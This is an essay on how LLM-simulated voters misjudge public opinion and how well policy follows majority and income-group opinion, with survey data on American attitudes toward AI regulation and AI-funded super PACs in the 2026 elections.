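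Real models are less extreme than this, but on political questions they tend to err in the same direction. Bang and colleagues compared three models with three American surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. The newest and most capable model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the worst. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. A campaign that used their models to find the group that most favored an idea would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases.

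Simulated people in the same demographic group also give answers that are too alike. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of people who shared a sex, age group, education level and region. Two real people chose the same first and second answers 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated people did so 46% to 47% of the time.

Describing each persona more fully doesn't reliably help. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that adding up to eight personal traits didn't clearly improve results overall and made errors worse for some underrepresented groups. That study used two fairly small models, but *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) also found weak results for subgroups across 18 models, along with severe sensitivity to prompt wording. Making the answers more random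 adds variety, but the personas then contradict themselves when asked again. Bang and colleagues' more detailed personas avoided much of this problem, though the personas' errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

The exaggeration may be worst for political identities, which people write about constantly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, simulated a Lithuanian workplace survey with 37 models. Switching a persona between ordinary employee and manager shifted its answers by about as much as those groups really differ. Even so, the best model only matched a statistical method that used no language model.

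*Using AI for Political Polling* claims that synthetic respondents can supply data on "populations too small to measure robustly", which is one of their main attractions. But in Verasight's tests, errors for subgroups averaged more than 10 points even on Trump's approval. And if a group is too small to poll, a campaign has no good way to check the model's estimates for it.

### How a message changes opinion

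A model could be wrong about how many people support a rent cap and still correctly predict how much an argument would change that support. If the argument lowers real support from 62% to 59% and simulated support from 50% to 47%, the simulation has correctly predicted the 3-point drop.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues. According to Madden, GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social-science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so their results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

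In more recent tests, language models have predicted the direction of effects better than their size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three foreign-policy experiments, including one that changed whether a choice was about lives saved or lives lost and another that changed who had supposedly written a proposal. GPT-4o got the result right in all three experiments on individuals. When people decided in groups, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, likewise reproduced the direction of several effects in an experiment on how accurate people think information is. But the size of the effects, and which people were affected most, varied from model to model.

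Knowing only whether each message raises or lowers support is of little use to a campaign choosing among messages. If all ten drafts of the governor's argument reduce support for the cap, a model that correctly predicts this for each draft still can't identify the best one. The campaign needs a predicted ranking that closely matches the real one, as measured by the correlation *r* in the earlier formula. The differences between messages are also small. In the 2020 downballot races, the true effects of ads varied by only about half a point. *Your synthetic audience looks and sounds like your consumer* (2026), from the message consultancy Maslansky, reports that typical personas could pick out relevant and clear messages but consistently failed to predict how subtle changes in wording affected persuasion. The firm has its own services to sell, but its account fits the academic results.

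*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that lifelike answers don't show that simulated voters react to messages as real voters do. A persona can sound like a worried landlord yet react to an argument in a way no real landlord would.

### The Shin-Kori test

Jang and colleagues also tested simulations against real citizens who had heard both sides of an argument. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens studies and discusses an issue and answers surveys along the way.

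The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the same question, read short summaries of both sides, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

| | At the start | After reading the arguments | After discussion |
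|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna agents | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash agents | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across six models | 28.7% to 89.0% | 34.0% to 63.3% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The agents matched neither the real participants' starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Reading the arguments slightly raised support for the reactors among real people but lowered it in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. Discussion barely changed the real panel's opinions, while all six models ended with a majority against construction. A government that had run the simulation instead of the poll would have concluded that an informed public wanted to abandon the reactors.

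Debating had little effect on the agents' final positions, even though the debates looked like real deliberation. When each agent could see only its own remarks, the final results differed by at most 9 points. The agents were also far too easily swayed by remarks attributed to them. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the agent had said earlier, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides.

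The test was harder for the agents in some ways than it could have been. They received short summaries, whereas the real panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators. They also had only five facts about each person to work from, so we can't infer from the results how well copies based on long interviews would do. But many campaigns would have profiles with about as little detail.

### Rules for simulated focus groups

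The rules in *Fake Plastic Voters* start with what a party wants to learn. If it wants to discover what matters to voters and how they form their views together, Novelli and colleagues say real people must always take part and no simulation can replace them. They allow simulations more freely for narrower tasks, such as comparing slogans or rehearsing an opponent's attack, where the rules depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

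| If the result is wrong | Example | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Only internal work suffers | A rough shortlist of messages | Personas from a prompt are acceptable |
| The party makes a limited, reversible mistake | Scheduling or draft answers to common questions | Personas built from voter data, preferably checked with real people |
| The mistake spreads widely | Paid advertising or targeting | Personas checked with real people, then a live focus group or experiment before release |

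In one example, a party simulates swing voters' reactions to three messages. Message A does best, but real focus groups prefer B and raise doubts about A that did not come up in the simulation. The party chooses B, uses a simulation to rehearse attacks on its cost, revises the message, and tests it on people again.

The rules seem sensible, but their effect on representation is uncomfortable. They let the governor use cheap simulations to compare twenty descriptions of the weak bill, while finding out what tenants want still requires expensive human research. Under these rules, AI would cut the cost of crafting messages to tenants much more than the cost of listening to them. Novelli and colleagues also rule out some uses altogether, including simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, and they worry that parties might start choosing policies mainly by their simulated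 popularity.

### Responding to the wrong public

A simulation can misjudge which policies constituents support, so choosing policies by their simulated popularity may not achieve what optimists want. In the district where 40% of people rent, 53% wanted the cap, but a legislator who trusted the simulation would vote against it and believe that most constituents agreed with that vote. The legislator would be sincere but would represent constituents no better than if he or she had ignored them.

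Officials who followed such a simulation could even look unusually responsive. Between the two districts in the table, real support falls by 9 points and simulated support by 20. Officials who matched their positions to the simulated figures would respond to differences between districts more than twice as strongly as real opinion warranted.

Simulations tend to miss people who differ from others like them, such as a landlord who supports the cap or a tenant who fears it will stop construction. Porter reports that Pew Research Center found AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Averaging can also hide the voters who care most. In the earlier veto example, one in twenty supporters of the cap would switch votes if the governor vetoed it. If every simulated supporter gave the typical answer, none would switch, and the governor would expect to lose no votes instead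 of the actual 31 per thousand.

In the interview with Karpas, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor who studies campaign technology, warns that if leaders use AI to learn what the public thinks and then "reflect that back to the public", they will create a shared reality with something artificial at its core. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* similarly warns that opinion research could lose "its anchor to the people it purports to represent".

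Suppose a simulation puts support for the cap at 50% when it is really 62%. The governor believes it, tells voters that the state is evenly divided, and argues against the cap. The experiments with legislators' letters showed that some voters adopt their representatives' positions. If one supporter in ten does so, real support falls to about 56%, which halves the simulation's error and makes it look more accurate than it was. This is only an illustration, and Stromer-Galley raises a concern without measuring the effect. Independent polls would also reveal the mistake, if they were still funded.

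Stromer-Galley doesn't think the older methods represented voters faithfully either. She says focus groups left out the poor and the rich and included too many white, educated, middle-class people. But a participant can at least say something the organizers didn't expect. Different focus groups are also likely to go wrong in different ways, while campaigns that rely on the same few models may all make the same mistakes.

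### Screening first, then asking people

Defenders of synthetic respondents can reply that campaigns should use them only to decide what to test on people. Zhu and colleagues recommend this for researchers, and Madden suggests using simulations to find problems in a survey before it goes out. On this view, a bad prediction wastes only a little money, because campaigns would still base their final decisions on real respondents.

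Simulated voters should also be compared with what campaigns use now. The version of *Using AI for Political Polling* on the website of Harvard's Ash Center argues that AI will often anticipate voters' responses at least as well as a human political expert. Professionals did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, so even a quite poor simulation can improve on a consultant's instinct.

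Real answers can also correct simulated ones. In a method called prediction-powered inference, researchers simulate a large group, poll a small one, and use the poll to measure the simulation's error:

estimate = *M* + (*R* − *P*)

*M* is average support in the large simulated group, *R* is support among the people polled, and *P* is what the model predicted for those same people. If *M* is 50%, *R* is 62% and *P* is 51%, the model underestimated support among the people polled by 11 points. Adding those 11 points to *M* gives an estimate of 61% and largely cancels out the simulation's bias.

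How much adding simulated answers improves a human poll depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If its predictions correlate with real answers at 0.5 and researchers weight them optimally, a poll of 400 people can be as precise as one of about 533. At a correlation of 0.2, it is only as precise as a poll of about 417. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved estimates from an unrepresentative human sample. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng's models predicted individuals no better than a table of the most common answer in each demographic group. Pollsters already adjust for demographics, so the model may add little.

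A real test can also miss the people the simulation left out. A test on 1,500 voters would include about 30 members of a group that makes up 2% of the electorate. That is too few to reliably detect even a 15-point drop in the group's support for the cap.

The biggest weakness in the defense is that the second step, testing with real people, is optional. Novelli and colleagues expect strategists under pressure to choose simulations, which take hours, over focus groups, which take weeks. They also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. After several elections of relying on simulations, a party's staff may lose the skill of interpreting real conversations. Parties that never had such staff have less to lose, and a simulation may be better for them than no research, but they are also the least able to pay for the real test.

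## Whether policy follows opinion

Officials can ignore even a perfect poll, so political scientists have compared public opinion directly with legislators' votes and the laws governments adopt. The results depend heavily on whether researchers measure responsiveness or congruence, and on whose opinion they count.

### Responsive in every district, right in none

Suppose a majority of voters in each of four districts supports rent caps down to a certain limit and opposes anything stricter. Each legislator follows local opinion closely but sympathizes with landlords, and so always stops two points short of the strictest cap the majority would accept.

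| District | Strictest cap a majority supports | Strictest cap the legislator supports | Majority's view of a 3% cap | Legislator's vote on a 3% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | Yes | No |
| B | 3% | 5% | Yes | No |
| C | 4% | 6% | No | No |
| D | 5% | 7% | No | No |

As with the three states in the earlier example, responsiveness is perfect (*β* is 1), yet none of the four takes the position the majority wants.

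A researcher who had only the votes on the 3% bill would see a different result. Two of the four votes match the majority, and the same would be true if the bill set the limit at 4% or 5%. Legislators who voted by flipping a coin would also match the majority half the time on average, whatever the majority wanted, which is why researchers usually compare congruence with 50%.

That benchmark suits individual votes better than it suits laws, because governments turn down most proposals. If a government adopts a share *a* of proposals at random and majorities support a share *m* of them, the expected congruence is

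*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

If a government decided each proposal by coin flip, policy would match majority opinion 50% of the time on average, however many proposals majorities supported. If it adopted 30% of proposals without regard to opinion, and majorities supported 60%, the two would match 46% of the time on average.

### How often votes and laws match the majority

Lax and Phillips found that state policies matched majority opinion about half the time. In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), Matsusaka looked at 10 high-profile issues in all 50 states and found a match 59% of the time. States where citizens could make laws by direct vote were 18% to 19% more likely to have the policy the majority wanted. Limits on campaign contributions and public funding of campaigns made no detectable difference.

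Like the earlier poll on "a rent cap", both studies rely on surveys, which usually leave out a law's details. Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, published online in October 2025, avoids this problem by using referendums. In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka found 33 such laws in 10 states with results by legislative district, and compared 4,192 legislators' votes with how their constituents voted on the same text.

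Legislators voted with the majority of voters 66% of the time, as would happen if they followed the majority on about a third of votes and flipped a coin on the rest. The figure probably understates agreement on legislation in general, because people rarely organize a referendum against a popular law. Legislators matched the majority 79.6% of the time on laws that voters upheld, compared with 48.8% on laws they repealed.

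Legislators' own ideology explained far more of their votes than anything else. They voted with the district majority 92.9% of the time when their ideology matched district opinion, but only 27.9% of the time when the two conflicted. Opinion still had some influence. Matsusaka estimates that a legislator who disliked a law on ideological grounds had a 20% chance of voting for it if 40% of the district supported it, and a 50% chance if 60% did.

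Most districts had elected a representative who generally shared their outlook. The mismatches came mainly from issues on which a district's voters disagreed with their usual side, as when Republican voters favored a higher minimum wage. A rent cap could easily be such an issue in a conservative district with many tenants.

Fear of losing the next election had little visible effect. Legislators from closely contested districts were no more likely than others to vote with the majority. Those barred by term limits from running again voted with it only 1 to 3 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Congruence was 17 points higher on laws that made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws the paper ignored. When Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislator, however, the gap shrank to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

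This is a problem for optimists, who expect officials to use better information because they want to be reelected. It is also a problem for Jacobs and Shapiro's account, because a legislator who doesn't expect to lose votes over a bill has little reason to pay for research on how to excuse the vote. Both accounts may fit governors and presidents better, since the public hears much more about a veto than about one legislator's vote.

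Matsusaka also tested whether legislators had simply misread their districts. Honest mistakes should be most common where opinion is evenly split and hard to judge. But even in districts where more than 70% of voters agreed, legislators ideologically opposed to the majority voted with it only 24% of the time. This test may underestimate how often legislators make honest mistakes, because politicians can also badly misjudge lopsided opinion, as Broockman and Skovron found with background checks.

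A law from Alaska is a clearer example. In 2000, the legislature allowed hunters to use airplanes to hunt wolves, less than four years after voters had banned the practice in a ballot initiative. Every legislator could look up how constituents had voted, so even a cheap poll would have added no new information. The bill passed the Senate 14 to 5 and the House 27 to 11, and voters then rejected it in 29 of the 40 House districts.

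### High responsiveness can accompany low congruence

The four invented districts show that responsiveness and congruence can diverge. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, used the same referendums to find out how often they do. He calculated both measures for each law in each chamber of each legislature, 66 cases in all, and found that responsiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence.

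Some of this mismatch is noise, because a state senate may have only a few dozen members, which makes the slope for one vote hard to estimate. Grouping the votes reduces the noise, but the mismatch remains.

| Laws | Votes that matched the district majority | Responsiveness (*β*) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters later upheld | 79.6% | 2.69 |
| Voters later repealed | 48.8% | 3.20 |

A *β* of 3.20 means that when one district is a point more favorable to a law than another, its legislator is about 3.2 points more likely to vote for it. By this measure, legislators represented voters better on the laws that voters overturned. The legislature had passed all of those laws, so many members had voted for them. The members who voted no tended to come from the most hostile districts, which produces a high *β*, while members from moderately hostile districts voted yes against their constituents' wishes.

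An official could also use responsiveness (*β*) to defend a policy misleadingly. A governor with data on every district could truthfully show that the state's rent policy is stricter where tenants want it stricter, while keeping it looser everywhere than a majority wants. Responsiveness is still useful for other purposes, such as testing whether officials respond when opinion changes. But a study that found AI tools had raised *β* would not show that voters were getting more of what they wanted.

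### Whose opinion counts

All these measures treat the public as a single body, but rich and poor people sometimes want different things. Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the best-known study of this difference, covers 1,779 proposed policy changes included in national surveys between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens used the survey data to estimate support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He and his assistants checked whether the federal government adopted the change within four years.

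Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, affluent people and organized interest groups each predicted government policy when tested separately. When they put all three into one model, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for affluent people barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.76. With the other groups neutral, a proposal had about an 18% chance of adoption if a fifth of affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four fifths did. The chance stayed near 30% regardless of how many middle-income people supported the proposal.

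"Affluent" here refers to people at the 90th percentile of income, whose households made about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page treat this group's views as a rough guide to those of the truly wealthy, and argue that a better measure would show that the wealthy have even more influence.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), reanalyzed the same data and counted how often middle-income and affluent people each got their way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals (89.6%) and disagreed on the other 185.

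| Who favored the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent but not the middle | 107 | 40 (37%) | 67 |
| The middle but not the affluent | 78 | 20 (26%) | 58 |

The affluent got their way 98 times (40 changes they favored were adopted and 58 they opposed were blocked), and middle-income people got theirs 87 times. That 53% to 47% split could be due to chance, but the affluent did have a real edge in getting new policies adopted. Their victories did not all favor the right. One was access to the abortion pill RU-486, which most affluent people supported and most middle-income people opposed.

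Both results can be true because Branham and colleagues measured whether people got the policies they wanted, while Gilens and Page tried to measure whether people's wishes had any effect. If donors and tenants both want a new bus line, the tenants will get it even from a governor who listens only to donors. Gilens (2015) rests his defense on this distinction in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. He and Page had already written that ordinary citizens often win, though as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory".

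Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell and the survey company Verasight, had argued that such coincidences explain why the middle doesn't revolt. In his rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), he says that people in the middle should be about as satisfied with policy as the affluent are. Gilens had pointed out that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favored. Enns replied that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. Those 20 could still matter a great deal if they included a major tax law.

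Bashir (2015) raised a more basic doubt about whether such data can separate the influence of groups with such similar views. Across the 1,779 proposals, support among the middle and the affluent has a correlation of 0.94. Gilens replied that recalculating the margins of error from 2,000 random resamples of the data gave almost identical results. This is good evidence that the estimates are stable if the model is right, but it can't show that the model is right. The model relies on an adjustment for survey error that lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78, and researchers have no direct way to check how large that adjustment should be.

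### How leaving out agreement changed the answer

Before the 2014 article, Gilens had tried to solve the same problem by keeping only the policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 points. He found that policy was "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens". Other researchers copied the method because it seems sensible to look at cases where people disagree to learn whom the government listens to.

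Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step can create the finding by itself. It leaves two groups of policies, those that the affluent support at least 10 points more than the poor do and those that they support at least 10 points less. Support among the poor therefore can't be above 90% in the first group or below 10% in the second. As a result, the policies the affluent like more tend to have low support among the poor, and the others tend to have high support.

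In Gilens's data, policies in the pile that the affluent like more are also more likely to become law at any given level of support. An invented example with 400 policies shows the effect of combining the two piles.

| Pile | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Policies | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent like them more | 30% | 50% | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| Affluent like them more | 60% | 80% | 50 | 25 (50%) |
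| Affluent like them less | 30% | 10% | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Affluent like them less | 60% | 40% | 150 | 45 (30%) |

Within each pile, a policy with 30 points more support among the poor is 10 percentage points more likely to be adopted. When the piles are combined, the relationship disappears. The government adopted 70 of the 200 policies with 30% support among the poor and 70 of the 200 with 60% support, so it appears to ignore the poor completely.

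For the affluent, combining the piles instead makes the link between support and adoption look stronger. Within each pile, 10 more points of support go with a 3.3-point higher chance of adoption, the same as for the poor. A line fitted to all 400 policies puts the increase at 4.6 points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

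Enns checked whether this could explain the real results, partly by simulating data in which support from the poor and support from the affluent mattered equally. The table shows how strongly each group's support predicted adoption in four of his analyses.

| Data | The poor (10th percentile) | The affluent (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's data and method | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated: both groups matter equally, same method | −0.01 | 0.49 |
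| Gilens's data, allowing for which pile a policy is in | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Simulated: only the affluent matter, piles balanced | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The second row reproduces Gilens's finding from a world constructed to make it false. In the fourth row, the government ignores the poor entirely, yet the corrected method gives them the same score as the affluent because the two groups' opinions are still correlated. The apparent equality in the third row is therefore not evidence that the government listens to both groups equally. Enns concludes that the data can't establish whether policy responds to the poor.

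To match the real data, Enns had to build into his "equal" simulation a higher chance of adoption for policies that the affluent like more than the poor do, which complicates the name. If the government gave both groups' support the same weight, then of two policies with equal support among the affluent, the one that the poor liked better should pass more often, but in the real data it passed less often.

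The statistician Andrew Gelman raised much the same concern with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), asking whether the earlier conclusions were so wrong in substance. Enns's article treats the advantage as unexplained. Some of the policies that benefited from it had little support among the affluent. In 1986, 17% of them supported a $700 million cut in Medicare, compared with 6% of the poor, and a better chance of passing that cut hardly served the other 83%. Interest groups, the very rich or politicians' own views could explain the pattern.

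The claim that policy ignores most Americans has lost its main support, but nobody has shown that policy responds to all Americans equally. Enns found that overall public opinion predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. But overall opinion correlates at 0.95 or more with the opinion of every income group he examined, so his finding can't show whose opinions influenced policy. The United States is not an obvious outlier either. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, concludes that published studies show smaller differences between income groups there than in other developed democracies.

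### A study that could tell the explanations apart

None of these studies measured AI message testing. Gilens's data end in 2002, and the referendum studies didn't record what research any legislator had seen. They also take opinion as given, although officials may have helped shape it. Enns suggests field experiments as one way around the problem of groups with similar views, and such experiments would also suit research on AI message testing.

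A vendor offering state legislators a tool that writes and tests messages could use a lottery to decide which half of the interested offices gets it now and which half waits two years. Limiting the lottery to interested offices matters because few legislators opened Kalla and Porter's free dashboard. If no vendor agrees to a lottery, researchers could compare offices that bought the tool with similar offices that didn't, before and after the purchase. That evidence would be weaker because an office may buy the tool just when it is preparing to defy its voters.

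Before anyone sends a message, researchers would survey people in each district about specific policies, such as a 3% cap covering nearly every home and a 10% cap with exemptions. They would then record what each legislator said in speeches, letters and ads, and how the legislator voted, including on amendments that weakened a bill. After the session, they would ask the same people what policy they now wanted, what they thought their legislator had voted for, and whether they would reelect the legislator.

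The invented averages below show what each explanation predicts. Every figure except those in the first column is a limit on annual rent increases.

| Offices | Voters want, before | Legislator calls for | Legislator votes for | Voters think the legislator voted for | Voters want, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 3% |
| With it: genuine responsiveness | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
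| With it: simulated responsiveness | 3% | 4% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| With it: successful persuasion | 3% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 6% |

Politicians who are genuinely responsive change their votes to match public opinion. Those who simulate responsiveness say what the public wants to hear but vote differently, and voters fail to notice the gap. In persuasion, voters' own opinions change.

The survey taken beforehand is needed to distinguish responsiveness from persuasion. Comparing votes only with later opinion would show a gap of two points in both cases, so the tool would appear to have improved representation either way. Matsusaka's referendums have this limitation because people voted on the laws months after their legislators did and after hearing both campaigns. He suggests treating the results as constituents' informed opinion, which is reasonable if the campaigns informed people, but less so if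 one side had found a very effective misleading message.

Let *W*₀ be what voters wanted before, *W*₁ what they wanted after, and *A* what the legislator voted for. Then

*A* − *W*₁ = (*A* − *W*₀) − (*W*₁ − *W*₀)

The gap can close because the legislator moved or because the voters did, and the equation shows how much each contributed. This is useful when both moved, which is probably the most common case. If a tool lowers *A* from 8% to 7% and raises *W* from 3% to 5%, the gap falls by three points, two of which come from voters moving.

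A legislator might also vote for the 8% cap, say so openly, and change nobody's view of rent caps, yet still lose fewer votes because a well-tested explanation made voters more willing to forgive the decision. The table would show almost no sign of this, and the researchers could detect it only through the question about reelection. The persuasion in the last row could also be either honest argument or manipulation. To tell which, the researchers would need to give some respondents full information about the policy, as in the earlier test of the governor's messages.

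The study would have to be large. If offices without the tool vote with the majority 66% of the time, reliably detecting a rise to 76% takes about 320 votes in each group, and more if colleagues influence one another. New Mexico's 112 legislators would be far too few for a study of a single bill. Detecting a one-point change in opinion would take roughly 39,000 respondents per group, though interviewing the same people twice would reduce that number considerably.

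Sharing between offices could spoil the comparison. If a party's leaders test messages and send the most effective ones to every member, offices without the tool will use them too. Researchers could instead assign the tool by lottery to whole party caucuses in different states, but they would have far fewer units to compare. They would also need to track bills that never reached a vote, because a legislator who learns that the strict cap is popular may find it safest to keep the bill off the floor.

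Finally, a study of sitting legislators could miss the tool's largest effect. In Matsusaka's data, representation depended mostly on whom voters had elected and much less on pressure afterward. If testing helps a candidate who opposes rent caps win in a district that favors them, the election has already reduced congruence before the legislature's first vote. Researchers could run a second lottery, among candidates before an election, and compare the legislative votes of those elected with what their districts had wanted before the campaign.

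## Public opinion, political talk and lawmaking on AI

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want more regulation of AI, but Congress had not passed a general AI law by early December 2026. Such a law would cover the companies whose language models campaigns use to write and test messages. Some of those companies' executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

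### What Americans want from AI policy

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. The center asked whether the government had done "too much," "too little" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 68% said too little and 8% said too much. In the spring, 65% had said too little, and the difference could be due to chance.

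When YouGov (2026) asked in the spring whether AI should be more or less regulated, 48% said "much more" and 27% said "somewhat more." Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly," while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

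| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Should it keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? (Vigers and Lall) | 80% | 88% | 79% |

The gap between the parties is 22 points on Annenberg's question and 9 on Gallup's. One likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record under a Republican president, while Gallup asked only about rules.

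Americans also support some specific rules. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% would require companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share want independent reviews before companies deploy those systems, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

None of these figures measures salience. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent, but voters can consider many issues urgent and still choose a candidate based on only one of them.

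Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, seem to matter more to voters. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new ones "in your area" rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. In November 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

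### How much depends on the question

Opinion is much less clear on whether federal law should override state AI laws. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. But in *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, only 16% of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

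The two results are compatible, since a person can want Congress to lead and still want states to act while it doesn't. A senator who wants to override state laws can truthfully cite the 52%, and an opponent the 70% who would leave states some authority.

Competition with other countries gives politicians a similar choice. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% favored keeping safety rules, at least 59% must have held both views. A candidate could appeal to most of these people by promising either rules or American leadership. The desire to lead may not be very strong, though. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to rate the importance of leading the world in AI on a scale, only about four in ten called it extremely or very important.

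Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters still choose AI rules when warned that the country could lose its lead. FIRE, a free-speech group, found that 72% of Americans were concerned about AI regulation that officials could use to criminalize criticism of themselves. Opponents of regulation would probably persuade more people by arguing that it threatens free speech than by warning about competition with China.

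Similar questions can give quite different results. In March 2025, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center (2025). But when Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government," 62% expressed little or none in 2024 and 67% did in 2026, according to its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of doubters fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, so many people were probably judging whoever was in office.

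Because the pollsters questioned different people at different times, these comparisons are not message tests, and a gap between two polls may reflect more than wording.

Neither the AI industry's political groups nor their opponents seem to have published a randomized survey experiment on AI regulation. One of the nearest substitutes is Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), which reports that the most appealing approach to building data centers is one that protects consumers from both high costs and environmental damage. This finding could help a candidate choose a policy or slogan, but it doesn't show whether hearing about the approach changes anyone's vote.

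### What candidates said

Candidates who talked about AI focused mostly on technology companies and electricity bills. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns used what it calls "tech accountability" messages in paid ads. It found them in 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said that Big Tech's data centers were raising residents' bills. Other candidates called for pauses on data centers, warned of AI's dangers, or linked AI to denials of health coverage.

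Tech Oversight, which advocates tougher rules on the tech industry, says that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Its comparison with 2026 probably exaggerates how much campaigns changed, because its search terms for 2026 also included "data center," "surveillance" and "online safety."

Tech Oversight also says that campaigns do "diligent polling, message testing, and vetting" before they spend heavily on an ad. It concludes that more than 130 Democratic campaigns found that these messages would help them, but it publishes no test results. Some of those campaigns surely tested their ads. Others may have copied a nearby campaign, followed advice from the national party or read the public polls on data centers. If one consultant tested a message and recommended it to 40 candidates, their ads would reflect only one finding.

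Voters may also learn little from the ads about what the winners will do. A voter who backs a candidate for promising to make data centers pay for their electricity has expressed no view on whether AI companies should have to publish their safety tests.

### What AI money paid for

Most AI money in the election came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its $125 million came from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

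The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network. The restriction may have a limited effect if Anthropic's money pays for other work and frees other donors' money for campaigns.

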